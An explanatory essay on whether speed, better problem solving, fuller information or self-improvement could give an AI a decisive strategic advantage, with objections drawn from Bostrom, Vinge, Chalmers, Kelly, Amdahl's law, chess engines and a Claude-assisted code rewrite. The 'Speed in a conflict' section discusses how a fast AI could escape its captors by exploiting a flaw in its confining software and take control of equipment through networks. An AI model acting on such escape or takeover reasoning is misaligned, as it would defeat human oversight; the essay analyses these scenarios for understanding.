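# Speed, problem solving, information and self-improvement as sources of superintelligence, and the objections to each

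## What the four proposed sources are, and what counts as a decisive advantage

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive domains, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argued that such a machine could determine the fate of humanity. The worry is that it might pursue goals at odds with human interests and be too capable for anyone to stop. Anyone who argues this has to explain what would make the machine superior. Writers on the subject have proposed four sources: faster computation, better algorithmic problem solving, better decisions from fuller information, and self-improvement without human help.

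Speed is the easiest of the four sources to picture. If a translator needs three months to translate a novel and a machine produces an equally good translation in a minute, the two differ only in speed.

Better problem solving means reaching an answer with less computation. A courier with twenty parcels can visit the addresses in about 2.4 quintillion orders, and a computer that checked a billion every second would take about 77 years to check them all. A good routing program finds a short route almost at once because it ignores nearly all of the possible orders.

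More information helps even when the reasoning stays the same. A doctor with two thousand patients will probably never notice that a drug harms one person in ten thousand, while a program with access to a whole country's health records might.

In self-improvement, an AI system writes a better training program, the successor trained with it writes an even better one, and so on. This is called recursive self-improvement, and if each round of gains comes faster than the last, the process is an intelligence explosion.

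### Better than a person, better than an organisation, able to prevail

Discussions of superintelligence often conflate three claims. The first is that a machine is better than any human at some task, as chess programs already are. A stronger claim is that a machine is better than every human organisation. A company or a state can do things that none of its members could do alone, such as designing and building an airliner. The strongest claim is that the machine could prevail against those organisations if they used their money, laws and armies to resist it.

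Bostrom calls the power to prevail against all opposition a decisive strategic advantage. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015), a critique of his argument, quotes him as requiring a technological lead large enough "to achieve complete world domination". A machine that only made its owner the richest company on earth would not meet this standard.

Definitions of superintelligence, by contrast, tend to compare a system with an individual human. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. His "AI++", which he equates with superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A system could be AI+ and still do worse than a well-run laboratory with a thousand staff.

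Organisations also have weaknesses, however. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to one chapter of Bostrom's book, describes companies, governments and academic fields as collective intelligences that move more slowly than their members. In its example, when someone steals chewing gum from the retail chain Target, an employee can react as quickly as any other person, but the company's collective intelligence contributes only the procedures and incentives it worked out beforehand, perhaps over months or years. The statistician I. J. Good (1962) had earlier identified one cause of this slowness. He wrote that human committees have to communicate by speech, whereas machines that communicated with one another could act as a single machine.

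A lead in one ability also does not guarantee a lead in conflict. Chalmers pointed out that the ability most likely to drive its own improvement may be something like programming, while people care about a machine's ability to do science, make weapons or take over the world. Those abilities will grow explosively along with programming only if they correlate with it, and he called the extent of the correlation a substantive open question. Whether capability of any kind leads to power is a further question.

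### Who proposed what

The modern argument begins with self-improvement. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In the passage that Chalmers took as his starting point, Good defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, which would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make.

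Chalmers's quotation omits Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was more guarded about speed. In a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he expected computers to reach a pulse rate perhaps a million times the brain's, but thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to do a very large number of things in parallel.

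Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, put speed at the centre. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, started from a comparison with evolution. Natural selection tries out solutions in the world itself, at the pace of generations. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would, he argued, open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals. He called the result the Singularity, a point past which existing models of the future stop working, and said that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes to it:

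- computers that become superhumanly intelligent,
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users,
- interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman,
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Vinge also saw that speed might not be enough. He called a human-equivalent mind with a faster clock only "weakly" superhuman. "Strong" superhumanity would be a different kind of mind, which he found hard to describe. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubted that a thousand years of dog thoughts would add up to any human insight.

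Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with three premises: there will be AI; if there is AI, there will soon be AI+; and if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. He qualified each premise with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision to stop. The step to AI++ depends on his proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every system can design a successor that exceeds it in intelligence by at least the same ratio, then after enough generations intelligence will pass any finite level.

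Chalmers also distinguished the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which needs no gain in the quality of thought, and either could happen without the other. Suppose that designers double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time, and that they run on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, so all the doublings fit within four years. Chalmers accepted that physics would stop this well short of infinite speed, but he saw little reason to think that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits.

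Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on work that divides into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. The three are good at different tasks at first, but Bostrom held that each could eventually create the others, so all could accomplish the same things in the long run.

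These forms do not match the four sources exactly. Speed appears in both lists. Quality covers better problem solving and, at least in part, the use of more information than a person could take in. Collective superintelligence has no counterpart among the sources, and there is some reason to treat it as a substitute for speed. *Superintelligence 5* uses the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. A group has to spend effort dividing the task and communicating, which a single fast mind avoids. Self-improvement is not one of Bostrom's three forms because it is a way of reaching superintelligence of any form.

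### The argument in numbered premises

Bostrom spread his argument over a whole book. Benthall reduced it to propositions, which run as follows in paraphrase:

1. If one system is intelligent enough compared with the others, it will gain a decisive strategic advantage and decide what becomes of the world.
2. A system that undergoes an intelligence explosion is likely to gain such an advantage.
3. A system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") divided by its resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance").
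4. If a system works on improving itself, that effort increases with its intelligence, and growth accelerates rapidly as long as resistance is low enough.
5. Any intelligent system will have or develop the aim of becoming more intelligent, because intelligence serves its other aims.
6. A machine is unlikely to have goals that match human values.
7. Resistance to improvement is likely to be lower in machines than in humans, because of the physical properties of computers.
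8. A system whose intelligence grows exponentially is undergoing an intelligence explosion that will lead to a decisive strategic advantage.
9. Part of becoming more intelligent in a domain is becoming better at making predictions in it.

Benthall attributed the first seven propositions directly to Bostrom, considered Bostrom implicitly committed to the eighth, and added the ninth himself. He then concentrated on Propositions 2 to 5, which concern the growth of intelligence. Economists later put this part of the argument into equations.

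Propositions 2 to 5 and Proposition 8 rely on self-improvement. Proposition 7 involves faster computation, since speed is one of the physical properties that distinguish computers from brains. Proposition 3 also involves problem solving, because finding an improvement to an AI system is itself a problem, and Benthall noted that some improvements may take much more searching to find than others. Proposition 9 involves fuller information, because predictions depend on data. Proposition 6 concerns the machine's goals and adds nothing to its power.

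Proposition 1 requires a sufficient lead in intelligence, regardless of how the system gained it. If people built a machine that was fast enough, good enough at solving problems, or well enough informed, it would meet this condition without ever rewriting its own code. An objection that refutes the intelligence explosion therefore would not rule out the other three sources.

The claims about tasks, organisations and conflict are also easiest to confuse in Proposition 1. Bostrom counted governments as intelligent systems alongside people, emulated brains and computers, so the lead has to be over governments too. The abilities he thought would matter include strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity, and a machine could be far ahead in one of them but ordinary in the rest. Benthall accepted the proposition provisionally because it was beyond the scope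 of his paper.

### Four forms of objection

Critics have aimed different arguments at each source, but nearly all of them take one of four forms.

- A ceiling on performance: some tasks have a best possible result, and more intelligence adds nothing once a player has reached it, as anyone finds who tries to beat a careful child at noughts and crosses.
- Diminishing returns: each gain buys a smaller one, so that in Chalmers's example an increase of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent and then 2.5 per cent, a series that levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point.
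- A bottleneck outside the machine: some step, such as running an experiment, collecting data or building hardware, does not speed up with the machine's thinking and so limits the whole.
- Rivals who gain the same thing: if other companies, states or machines improve at a similar pace, even an enormous gain in ability may produce no lead.

Benthall's objection relied on ceilings and outside bottlenecks. He modelled a reasoner that updates its beliefs on evidence by Bayes' rule. Once its calculations are perfectly accurate, they cannot become more so, and it cannot run faster than its hardware allows. To get better data it has to interact with the world, and how hard that is depends on its surroundings. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious limit on self-amplification itself. He also allowed that an AI+ that was not the first of its kind might be blocked by others.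 But he thought the most likely obstacle was that people, or the machines themselves, might choose not to build the next generation.

### The dispute in late 2026

Some leading figures in the industry now say the process is under way. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun that year. In the November essay *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) described a wider group, centred on AI safety and the rationalist and effective altruist communities, who share what he called the "superintelligence perspective". They expect AI to automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years. They expect this to lead quickly to systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, and they expect those systems to transform the world very soon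 afterwards.

None of that amounts to a decisive strategic advantage. Someone could accept all of it and still expect several superintelligences under different owners, none able to dominate the rest.

Williams placed himself among the "responsible" sceptics, who accept that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle replicate any human ability, but doubt the rest of the case for superintelligence. He counted the psychologist Steven Pinker, the AI policy researcher Séb Krier and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in this camp. In his view, their best arguments support slower self-improvement, a more uneven and less powerful superintelligence, and more gradual change, but not a different overall direction. He knew of no decisive sceptical argument, and he thought believers had forecast AI capabilities better than many of their critics had. In a 2022 tournament, a group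 of forecasters with proven records put the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025.

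## A mind that runs thousands of times faster than a human one

Bostrom's standard example of a speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation, a program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to think as its owner did. In the passage reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), an emulation running at 10,000 times the speed of a biological brain reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

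The arithmetic is roughly right. A mind running 10,000 times faster than a human one would take 3.6 seconds to read a book that takes a person ten hours. In a four-hour afternoon it could do 40,000 hours of thinking, or about twenty years of full-time work, and a calendar day would be equivalent to about 27 years.

The outside world would seem to slow down by the same factor. Bostrom imagined watching a dropped teacup drift towards the carpet for several hours, though an hour and a quarter is closer, since a cup falls one metre in a little under half a second. A person who took two seconds to answer a question would keep the emulation waiting for five and a half hours. A message that needed a fifth of a second to reach a distant server and return would seem to take more than half an hour. *Superintelligence 5* mentions that such a mind might cope partly by being very small or by living in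 a virtual environment, but neither would help it with a task that depends on people, laboratories or factories.

### From clock rates to speed of thought

A speed-up of 10,000 is modest next to the figure usually used to introduce the subject. Bostrom compared neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second (200 Hz), with processors that run at about two billion cycles a second (2 GHz), a ratio of ten million. He also estimated that electronic components could communicate about two million times faster than neurons do.

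Neither ratio measures speed of thought. A neuron combines signals from thousands of others before it fires, which is far more than a processor does in one cycle. The brain's neurons also all work at the same time. Suppose a single 2 GHz processor had to update 100 billion simulated neurons and needed only one cycle for each. One round of updates would take 50 seconds. A brain can do the same in 5 milliseconds, so the simulation would run 10,000 times slower than the brain. It would take 10,000 processors to match the brain and 100 million to think 10,000 times faster, and they would have to exchange their results without delay.

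A better argument for very fast minds allows for the difference between a neuron and a transistor. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, assumes that doing the work of one neural spike takes a thousand sequential transistor operations. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even at a thousand operations per spike, the circuit would be 10,000 times faster than the neuron.

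The supplement presents this as a claim about what physics permits. The thousand operations cover a spike's passage along a neuron but not the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. Scientists have no agreed figure for that computation, though according to the supplement it is unlikely to need well over a thousand steps in series. The calculation also assumes as many special-purpose circuits as the job requires. It therefore gives a reason to think that minds much faster than human ones are possible, but no estimate of when anyone could build one or what it would cost to run.

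### The fast-thinking dog

Even if such a machine existed, it might be fast without being clever. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) used Vinge's example of a fast-thinking dog to argue against runaway growth in machine intelligence, noting that a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess. Walsh, an AI researcher, expected machines to surpass human intelligence in 30 or 40 years, but he did not think faster chips alone would be enough. Human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and he saw no clear way to replace those with a higher clock speed.

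Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that nobody has run the experiment. Trainers have taught animals to use some sign language and do basic arithmetic. He argued that a dog's brain is a neural network much like a human's, so with thousands of years of training a dog might learn to play a decent game of chess. Even if dogs lack the necessary brain structures, that may not matter, because some people missing most of their brain tissue have nearly normal abilities. He also compared the dog to Intel's 286, an early processor that is too slow to recognise live speech but could if it ran faster. He added that IQ tests are mostly timed, so a faster mind would score higher.

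The comparison with the 286 assumes that the processor already has a speech-recognition program. If it had only a spreadsheet, no increase in speed would make it recognise speech, and the dispute is about whether a dog's brain has anything like the right program. The patients with missing tissue show how well a human brain can reorganise itself, but that is weak evidence about dogs. Timed tests reward speed, but extra time helps only with questions the person could eventually answer.

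The dog argument is weaker against Bostrom's emulation, which starts with human abilities. Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, argued that even human-level thinking would be more effective if it ran a thousand times faster. At that speed, machine scientists could go from high-school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. Einstein said he had found the puzzle behind special relativity ten years before he solved it, so four days would be a fairer estimate, though a machine that fast would still be extraordinary.

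Enough speed might also change the quality of thought. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, points out that neurons fire so slowly that a brain can fit only about 100 successive steps into a one-second thought. Brains compensate by doing many steps in parallel, but for many problems the best parallel method needs far more computation than the best step-by-step method. A machine that could take billions of successive steps in a second could use methods that a brain cannot.

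Speed adds less to long chains of reasoning than it seems to, because people already work through them by thinking for hours and writing down intermediate results. They also give calculations with billions of steps to computers. A fast mind would gain most where a long chain needs human judgement at every step, because people can't do that quickly or give it to a computer.

### Thinkism and Amdahl's law

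Einstein relied on decades of other people's experiments, and Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, based his objection to fast minds on this kind of dependence. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, he used "thinkism" to mean the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was criticizing a scenario in which a new superhuman AI works out protein folding in a few hours and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later it receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building better machines.

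Kelly predicted that not much would happen the day after such an AI appeared. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Research on ageing has to wait for cells, whose metabolism nobody can speed up. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but researchers have to check the simulation against real cells, which takes as long as the real cells do. He accepted that a superhuman AI would accelerate science, but denied that its discoveries would come within days.

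The problem may get worse as a science matures. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, a commenter who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said that its discoverers put a sheet on a base, attached a few wires and took measurements at low temperature. Some years later, a publishable experiment might involve laying boron nitride between two sheets of graphene, placing wires at exact positions and destroying the base, while keeping every surface clean and smooth. Each of the commenter's own experiments was harder than the last. This is one person's account of one field, but where it holds, a growing share of research time goes into work that faster thinking does not shorten.

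Amdahl's law puts numbers on the objection. The computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed it in 1967 to show how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. Let *w* be the share of a project's time that goes on waiting and *s* the factor by which everything else speeds up. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*) / *s*).

If a ten-year project includes one year of waiting for experiments, *w* is 0.1. A mind that thinks 10,000 times faster does the other nine years of work in about eight hours, so the project takes a year and eight hours, which is slightly less than ten times faster. With infinitely fast thinking, it would take exactly a year, which is ten times faster.

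| Share of time spent waiting | Gain if thinking is 10 times faster | Gain if thinking is 10,000 times faster | Limit with infinitely fast thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 10.0 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 99 times | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 9.9 times | 909 times | 1,000 times |

Even a modest speed-up brings much of the possible gain. If a human spends a tenth of a task waiting, a mind that thinks ten times faster can achieve more than half of what an infinitely fast one could in the same time. The enormous speed-ups in Bostrom's example matter only for work that involves almost no waiting, such as pure mathematics. In AI research, much of the waiting is for computing power.

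### Whether fast thinkers need fewer experiments

The most promising reply to Kelly is that a fast thinker would reduce the amount of waiting, which Amdahl's law treats as fixed. *Think Twice* proposes four ways to do this: run experiments faster, make them smaller, run many at once, and choose better ones. Its example of running many at once is a robotic system that carries out 1,536 chemical experiments at the same time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each compound.

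Running experiments in parallel can avoid some of the waiting between them. Suppose a line of research needs five experiments in a row, and each has ten possible results that call for different next experiments. Instead of running five in sequence, a laboratory could simultaneously run all 11,111 experiments that might be needed. Eight of those robotic systems could handle them in one round. This doesn't work if each experiment uses a material produced by the previous one, and it is impractical if each experiment needs equipment as large as a particle collider.

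Some processes also cannot be sped up. Loosemore used the old example that nine women cannot produce a baby in one month. But he thought it hard to tell in advance which experiments are like this. Studying how chips form may seem to require waiting for a silicon crystal to grow, yet a clever enough experimenter might learn the same thing from a tiny, much faster test.

History offers some support for the idea that better thinking can substitute for more data, because useful knowledge has sometimes been within reach for centuries before anyone thought of it. According to *Think Twice*, people in Assyria had lenses at least 2,700 years ago, and lenses were widespread by about 1280, but nobody saw a cell until 1665. Ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight took place in 1783. These examples were picked with hindsight,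 so they don't show how many of today's unsolved problems are similar.

The boldest version of the claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. In *That Alien Message* (2008) he told a story about a very intelligent human civilisation that receives images from outside its universe. The images arrive so slowly that people have years to study each one, and they work out a great deal about the senders and their physics from very few images. Yudkowsky then claimed that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not yet as the leading one.

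In the 2023 post *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, the blogger titotal concluded that it could not. Three webcam frames are enough to estimate the apple's acceleration, but a constant downward pull or Newton's law of gravity would explain it. At the earth's surface, general relativity's corrections to Newton are smaller than one part in a billion, far too small for a webcam to detect. A reasoner that prefers simple explanations therefore has no reason to favour general relativity. It could include the theory in a very long list of possibilities, which is all that Yudkowsky strictly claimed, but the frames would not help it choose among them.

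*Think Twice* cites a similar example, a study in which half of the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of only 6 by 7 pixels, which takes about 168 bits to store. They already knew what Napoleon looked like, so they only needed enough information to distinguish him from the other faces they remembered. Someone who had never seen a portrait of him would have learned almost nothing from the picture. Likewise, a machine that knows a lot could learn much more from a new observation than one that knows little, whatever their speeds.

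Einstein's own case gives some support to both sides. One of the main pieces of evidence for general relativity was a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about since 1859. A faster thinker with the mathematics of the time might have explained it decades before Einstein did in 1915. But that thinker would still have needed the measurements of Mercury, which took many years because the anomaly is only about a hundredth of a degree per century. Fast thinking can make better use of existing data and avoid badly chosen experiments, but when two theories fit all the known data, someone still has to make a new observation to decide between them.

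### Software, where waiting is shortest

Fast minds should have a greater advantage in programming than in almost any other practical work, because a programmer can test an idea in seconds, without a laboratory or materials. A large project in May 2026 showed how much speed was possible.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's AI model Claude to translate Bun, a tool he created for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Users download Bun more than 22 million times a month. The Zig version had trouble with crashes and memory leaks, and Rust catches many errors of this kind before a program runs. Claude translated the whole program, 535,496 lines in 1,448 files, and Sumner merged the new version into Bun's main code after 11 days. He estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a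 year.

On those figures, calendar time fell by a factor of 33. Engineers' time fell more, about a hundredfold, because one engineer supervised the work. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at standard prices. The estimate of a year is Sumner's own, and he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

Most of this gain came from running many copies of Claude at once rather than from a single fast mind. At their peak, up to 64 copies together wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, or some 20 lines each. That is faster than a human programmer, but by far less than 10,000 times. In Bostrom's terms the arrangement was closer to a collective superintelligence, and it had the usual coordination problems. The copies soon began interfering with one another's unsaved changes, and Sumner had to forbid several common commands and divide the copies among four separate working areas.

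Writing the code took only a small part of the 11 days. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* put it at about two days, followed by around 12 hours of fixing errors that stopped the code from compiling. When the code was first written, none of the program worked. Much of the remaining time went into getting it to pass Bun's existing tests on six combinations of operating system and processor. In the first full run, 972 test files failed, and reducing that number to 23 took two days.

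Some of the delays came from the computer rather than from Claude's thinking. Sumner had forgotten to pay for faster disk access, so one slow search could stop all reading and writing for minutes. Some tests took more than a minute each, others wrote gigabytes of data, and the computer ran out of disk space and crashed several times. Faster copies of Claude would have waited just as long for the disk. A better-equipped computer would have helped, so spending more money can reduce some of the waiting.

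The task was also unusually well suited to fast work. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, so nobody had to find out what users wanted or decide which features to build. Tests with more than a million checks could show whether the new program did what it should. Sumner spent about three hours agreeing rules for the translation with Claude. After that, on most days, he watched for mistakes and changed the instructions when he found any.

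The gain also depends on when the work counts as finished. Anthropic began using the new version inside Claude Code, its own programming tool, on 17 June, 45 days after the work started. On 19 July, after 77 days, Willison (2026), a programmer, looked inside his own copy of Claude Code and found that it was running a version of Bun with no stable public release. By then Sumner's team had carried out 11 rounds of security review and had found and fixed 19 faults that the translation introduced. A version written by hand would also have needed checking after it was finished, so dividing Sumner's year by 77 days would understate the gain. Still, a translation that took days led to months of work before a general release.

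Wider data show a similar pattern. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), whose findings MIT Sloan described in *AI boosts worker productivity*, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

If the two percentages are treated as speed-ups, Amdahl's formula implies that about 64 per cent of the work behind a release did not get faster. This figure is only illustrative, because the 180 per cent is the top of a range, more code is not the same as quicker coding, and one release may contain much more than another. It is also unclear from the percentages whether the remaining time went on review, testing or deciding what to make. Downloads may have stayed flat for a different reason, since users do not need more programs just because programmers can produce them.

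The share of work that AI doesn't speed up can also shrink. In Sumner's project, copies of Claude did most of the reviewing as well as the writing, with at least two separate copies checking each change for reasons it would fail. If AI systems take over more of the steps around coding, releases could begin to catch up with code output, though user demand would not necessarily grow any faster.

### Speed in a conflict

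Vinge argued in *Technological Singularity* that people could not reliably confine even a mind whose only advantage was speed. If you were locked in your own home with only limited data from outside, he wrote, and your captors thought a million times more slowly than you, you would surely find a way to escape over years of your own time.

At that ratio, one minute for the captors is nearly two years for the prisoner. If a captor takes ten seconds to answer a question, the prisoner waits almost four months for the reply. The prisoner can prepare for every likely answer but cannot learn about the captors any faster than they reveal themselves. Escape is therefore easiest if the prisoner can study the weak point without them, as it could with a flaw in the software that confines it. The prisoner can then find and exploit the flaw at computer speed, and the captors may not notice until it has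 finished.

Holding power against armies and governments is harder. A fast mind could plan a campaign before its opponents had opened a meeting, and revise the plan after each of their moves. But it could not make a factory produce weapons in an afternoon or get ships across an ocean any sooner. If a plan needed a year of building, opponents would have a year to notice and cut off the mind's electricity. They could also run fast minds of their own if they had similar chips and software. Speed alone would come closest to a decisive strategic advantage if only one side had it and could win by taking control of existing equipment through computer networks.

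## Chess engines and the returns to deeper search

IBM's Deep Blue became the first computer to beat a reigning world chess champion in a match when it defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. Speed helped, but no computer is fast enough to check every possible sequence of moves. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) assumes about 30 possible moves at each turn and about 60 turns in a game, which gives 30^60, or roughly 4 × 10^88, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe.

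Exponential growth of this kind is called a combinatorial explosion, and faster hardware helps little with it. Looking four turns further ahead multiplies the number of sequences by 30^4, or 810,000, so a computer that ran a million times faster would gain only about four turns. Any program that plays well has to ignore nearly all of the possible games, and its strength depends on how well it chooses which ones to ignore.

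### How an engine chooses a move

Stockfish, a free program, is one of the strongest chess engines. Its developers begin their explanation of how it works with minimax, a simple form of search. The program tries each of its own moves and each possible reply, then scores every resulting position. It assumes the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose one move leads to a score of +3 or −5, depending on the reply, and another leads to +0.5 or +1. The first move is worth −5 and the second +0.5, so the program plays the second.

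A chess engine searches one half-move deeper at a time until its time runs out. If there are 30 possible moves at each turn, looking eight half-moves ahead means scoring about 656 billion positions, which would take about a week at a million positions a second. The developers estimate that a program without shortcuts could search no deeper than eight to ten half-moves.

The search nearly always stops before the game is over, so the program needs a way to judge unfinished positions. Programmers used to write the rules for this by hand. Since version 12, released in 2020, Stockfish has used a small neural network that learned from a huge number of positions to estimate who is winning. A score of +1 means a 50 per cent chance of beating an equally strong opponent.

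Three kinds of heuristic then cut down the search:

- pruning drops moves that look bad, though the program may return to them later,
- reductions give doubtful moves a shallow search to check that they really are bad,
- extensions search important moves, such as checks, more deeply than the rest.

Together they greatly reduce the number of positions to search. At a depth of 50 half-moves, Stockfish 15.1 searches on average about 1.5 moves at each step, or some 640 million positions in all, which would take about ten minutes at a million a second. Searching 30 moves at each step would mean about 7 × 10^73 positions. But because the program discards more than 90 per cent of moves, it sometimes misses a short checkmate that plain minimax would have found.

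### What survives of the argument from combinatorial explosion

Heylighen knew that heuristics get around the combinatorial explosion in chess, but he objected that they depend on knowledge of a particular kind of problem and do not obviously carry over to others. He argued that there is no limit to what could happen next in the real world, so nobody can examine every sequence of events that might matter. AI researchers call this difficulty the frame problem.

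Heylighen considered a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which tries to remove every obstacle in its way. Its list of obstacles would be endless, including every living person, hurricanes, termites, computer viruses, sunspots and nesting birds. It would have to compare all the possible remedies for each one, and the remedies interact. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but brings rust. He concluded that no agent, however intelligent, could ever eliminate all possible obstacles.

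A machine cannot list every obstacle it might meet, but it could be very powerful without doing so. Stockfish does not work out an answer to every possible reply, and it still beats every human player. A machine competing with people would need to deal with the likely obstacles better than they do, and people cannot list all the obstacles either. Heylighen himself thought that large language models avoid the explosion of possibilities because they learned from human writing which next steps are plausible. He was arguing mainly against the idea of a machine ruled by one rigid goal, which concerns a machine's goals more than its abilities.

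His point about where heuristics come from is stronger. Every chess game gives a clear result, and Stockfish's developers typically need tens of thousands of games to measure a small improvement. Human writing can teach a machine what people consider relevant, but to judge better than people, the machine also needs feedback on which of its own judgements were right. This feedback is easy to get in chess and feasible to get in programming, where tests give quick answers. A plan to win an election or a war might take years to produce one result, and that result could be due to luck.

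Even good feedback may not be enough. Walsh argued that heuristics also have fundamental limits, so even a superhuman intelligence that accepted approximate answers could not solve some classes of problem. This claim depends on formal results about computational complexity.

### How much more computation is worth

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 per cent, counting a draw as half a win, and one rated 200 points above should score about 76 per cent.

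*Useful data*, a collection of test results from the Stockfish project, includes a 1,000-game match between two copies of the program. One copy had about a minute per game, and the other had eight times as long. The copy with more time won 561 games and lost 5, an advantage of 218 Elo points, or about 73 for each doubling of time. When the shorter allowance was ten seconds, having eight times as long gave an advantage of about 393 points, or 131 for each doubling.

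Chess engines gain less and less from deeper search. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* describes a series of matches in which each doubling of the number of positions searched added less playing strength than the one before, until the gain was almost zero. The matches at the highest setting, 256 million positions, ran to only a few hundred games, so the results there are uncertain. The Chess Programming Wiki describes a similar experiment by Andreas Strangmüller with another engine, Komodo 9.3. A contributor to the forum discussion *Doubling of time control* (2016) extrapolated from such data that at a rating of about 3,700 to 3,800, a further doubling would gain nothing and every game between two copies of Komodo would be a draw. This is a guess based on one engine, and its rating scale does not match other rating lists.

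Better software has improved play more than a few doublings of speed would. In one set of five-second games, the switch to a neural network in Stockfish 12 added 174 points, while 20 per cent more time added about 40. Stockfish 14, from 2021, needs about six times as long as Stockfish 17, from 2024, to play equally well in ten-second games, and about 16 times as long in one-minute games. Three years of improvements to search and evaluation therefore helped as much as running the engine on a computer 6 to 16 times faster.

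Software progress also looks smaller at longer time controls. In the Computer Chess Index (2026) ratings, Stockfish gained 395 points between January 2020 and January 2026 at the shortest time control but only 225 at the longest.

Part of the decline comes from draws. According to Stockfish's developers, top engines of similar strength now draw nearly all their games from balanced openings. This is most likely because perfect play leads to a draw and the engines seldom make a losing mistake, though nobody has proved that chess is a draw. Testers get more decisive games by starting from positions that favour one side. In one-minute games, Stockfish 17 leads Stockfish 14 by 164 points from such positions but by only 72 from balanced ones. The newer program is much better in both cases, but the extra draws from balanced positions reduce its measured lead.

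A lead of 72 rating points means a score of about 60 per cent. An engine three years out of date can still take about 40 per cent of the points from its successor, presumably by drawing most of the games. This is a small example of the objection from rivals, which is that a large lead in skill brings little dominance when the other side is good enough to avoid losing.

### Playing without a knight, a rook or the queen

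Stockfish's developers say that rating the program on the human scale is almost impossible, because a person would have to win or draw at least a handful of games against it. Humans are not good enough to do that, so a close contest requires a handicap. Chess has a traditional one, called odds, in which the stronger side starts with fewer pieces.

Volunteers have built versions of another free engine, Leela Chess Zero, to play at odds. A normal engine is badly suited to this because it calculates against the best replies, against which a side that is a rook down will lose whatever it does. The first Leela bots used a setting that made the engine treat its opponent as weaker. The team later trained separate networks for particular handicaps, which were much stronger, according to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*.

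Two matches at knight odds illustrate the improvement. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara won six games against the first version, lost two and drew two. That December Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's, won one game against a specialised network, lost six and drew seven, as Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports.

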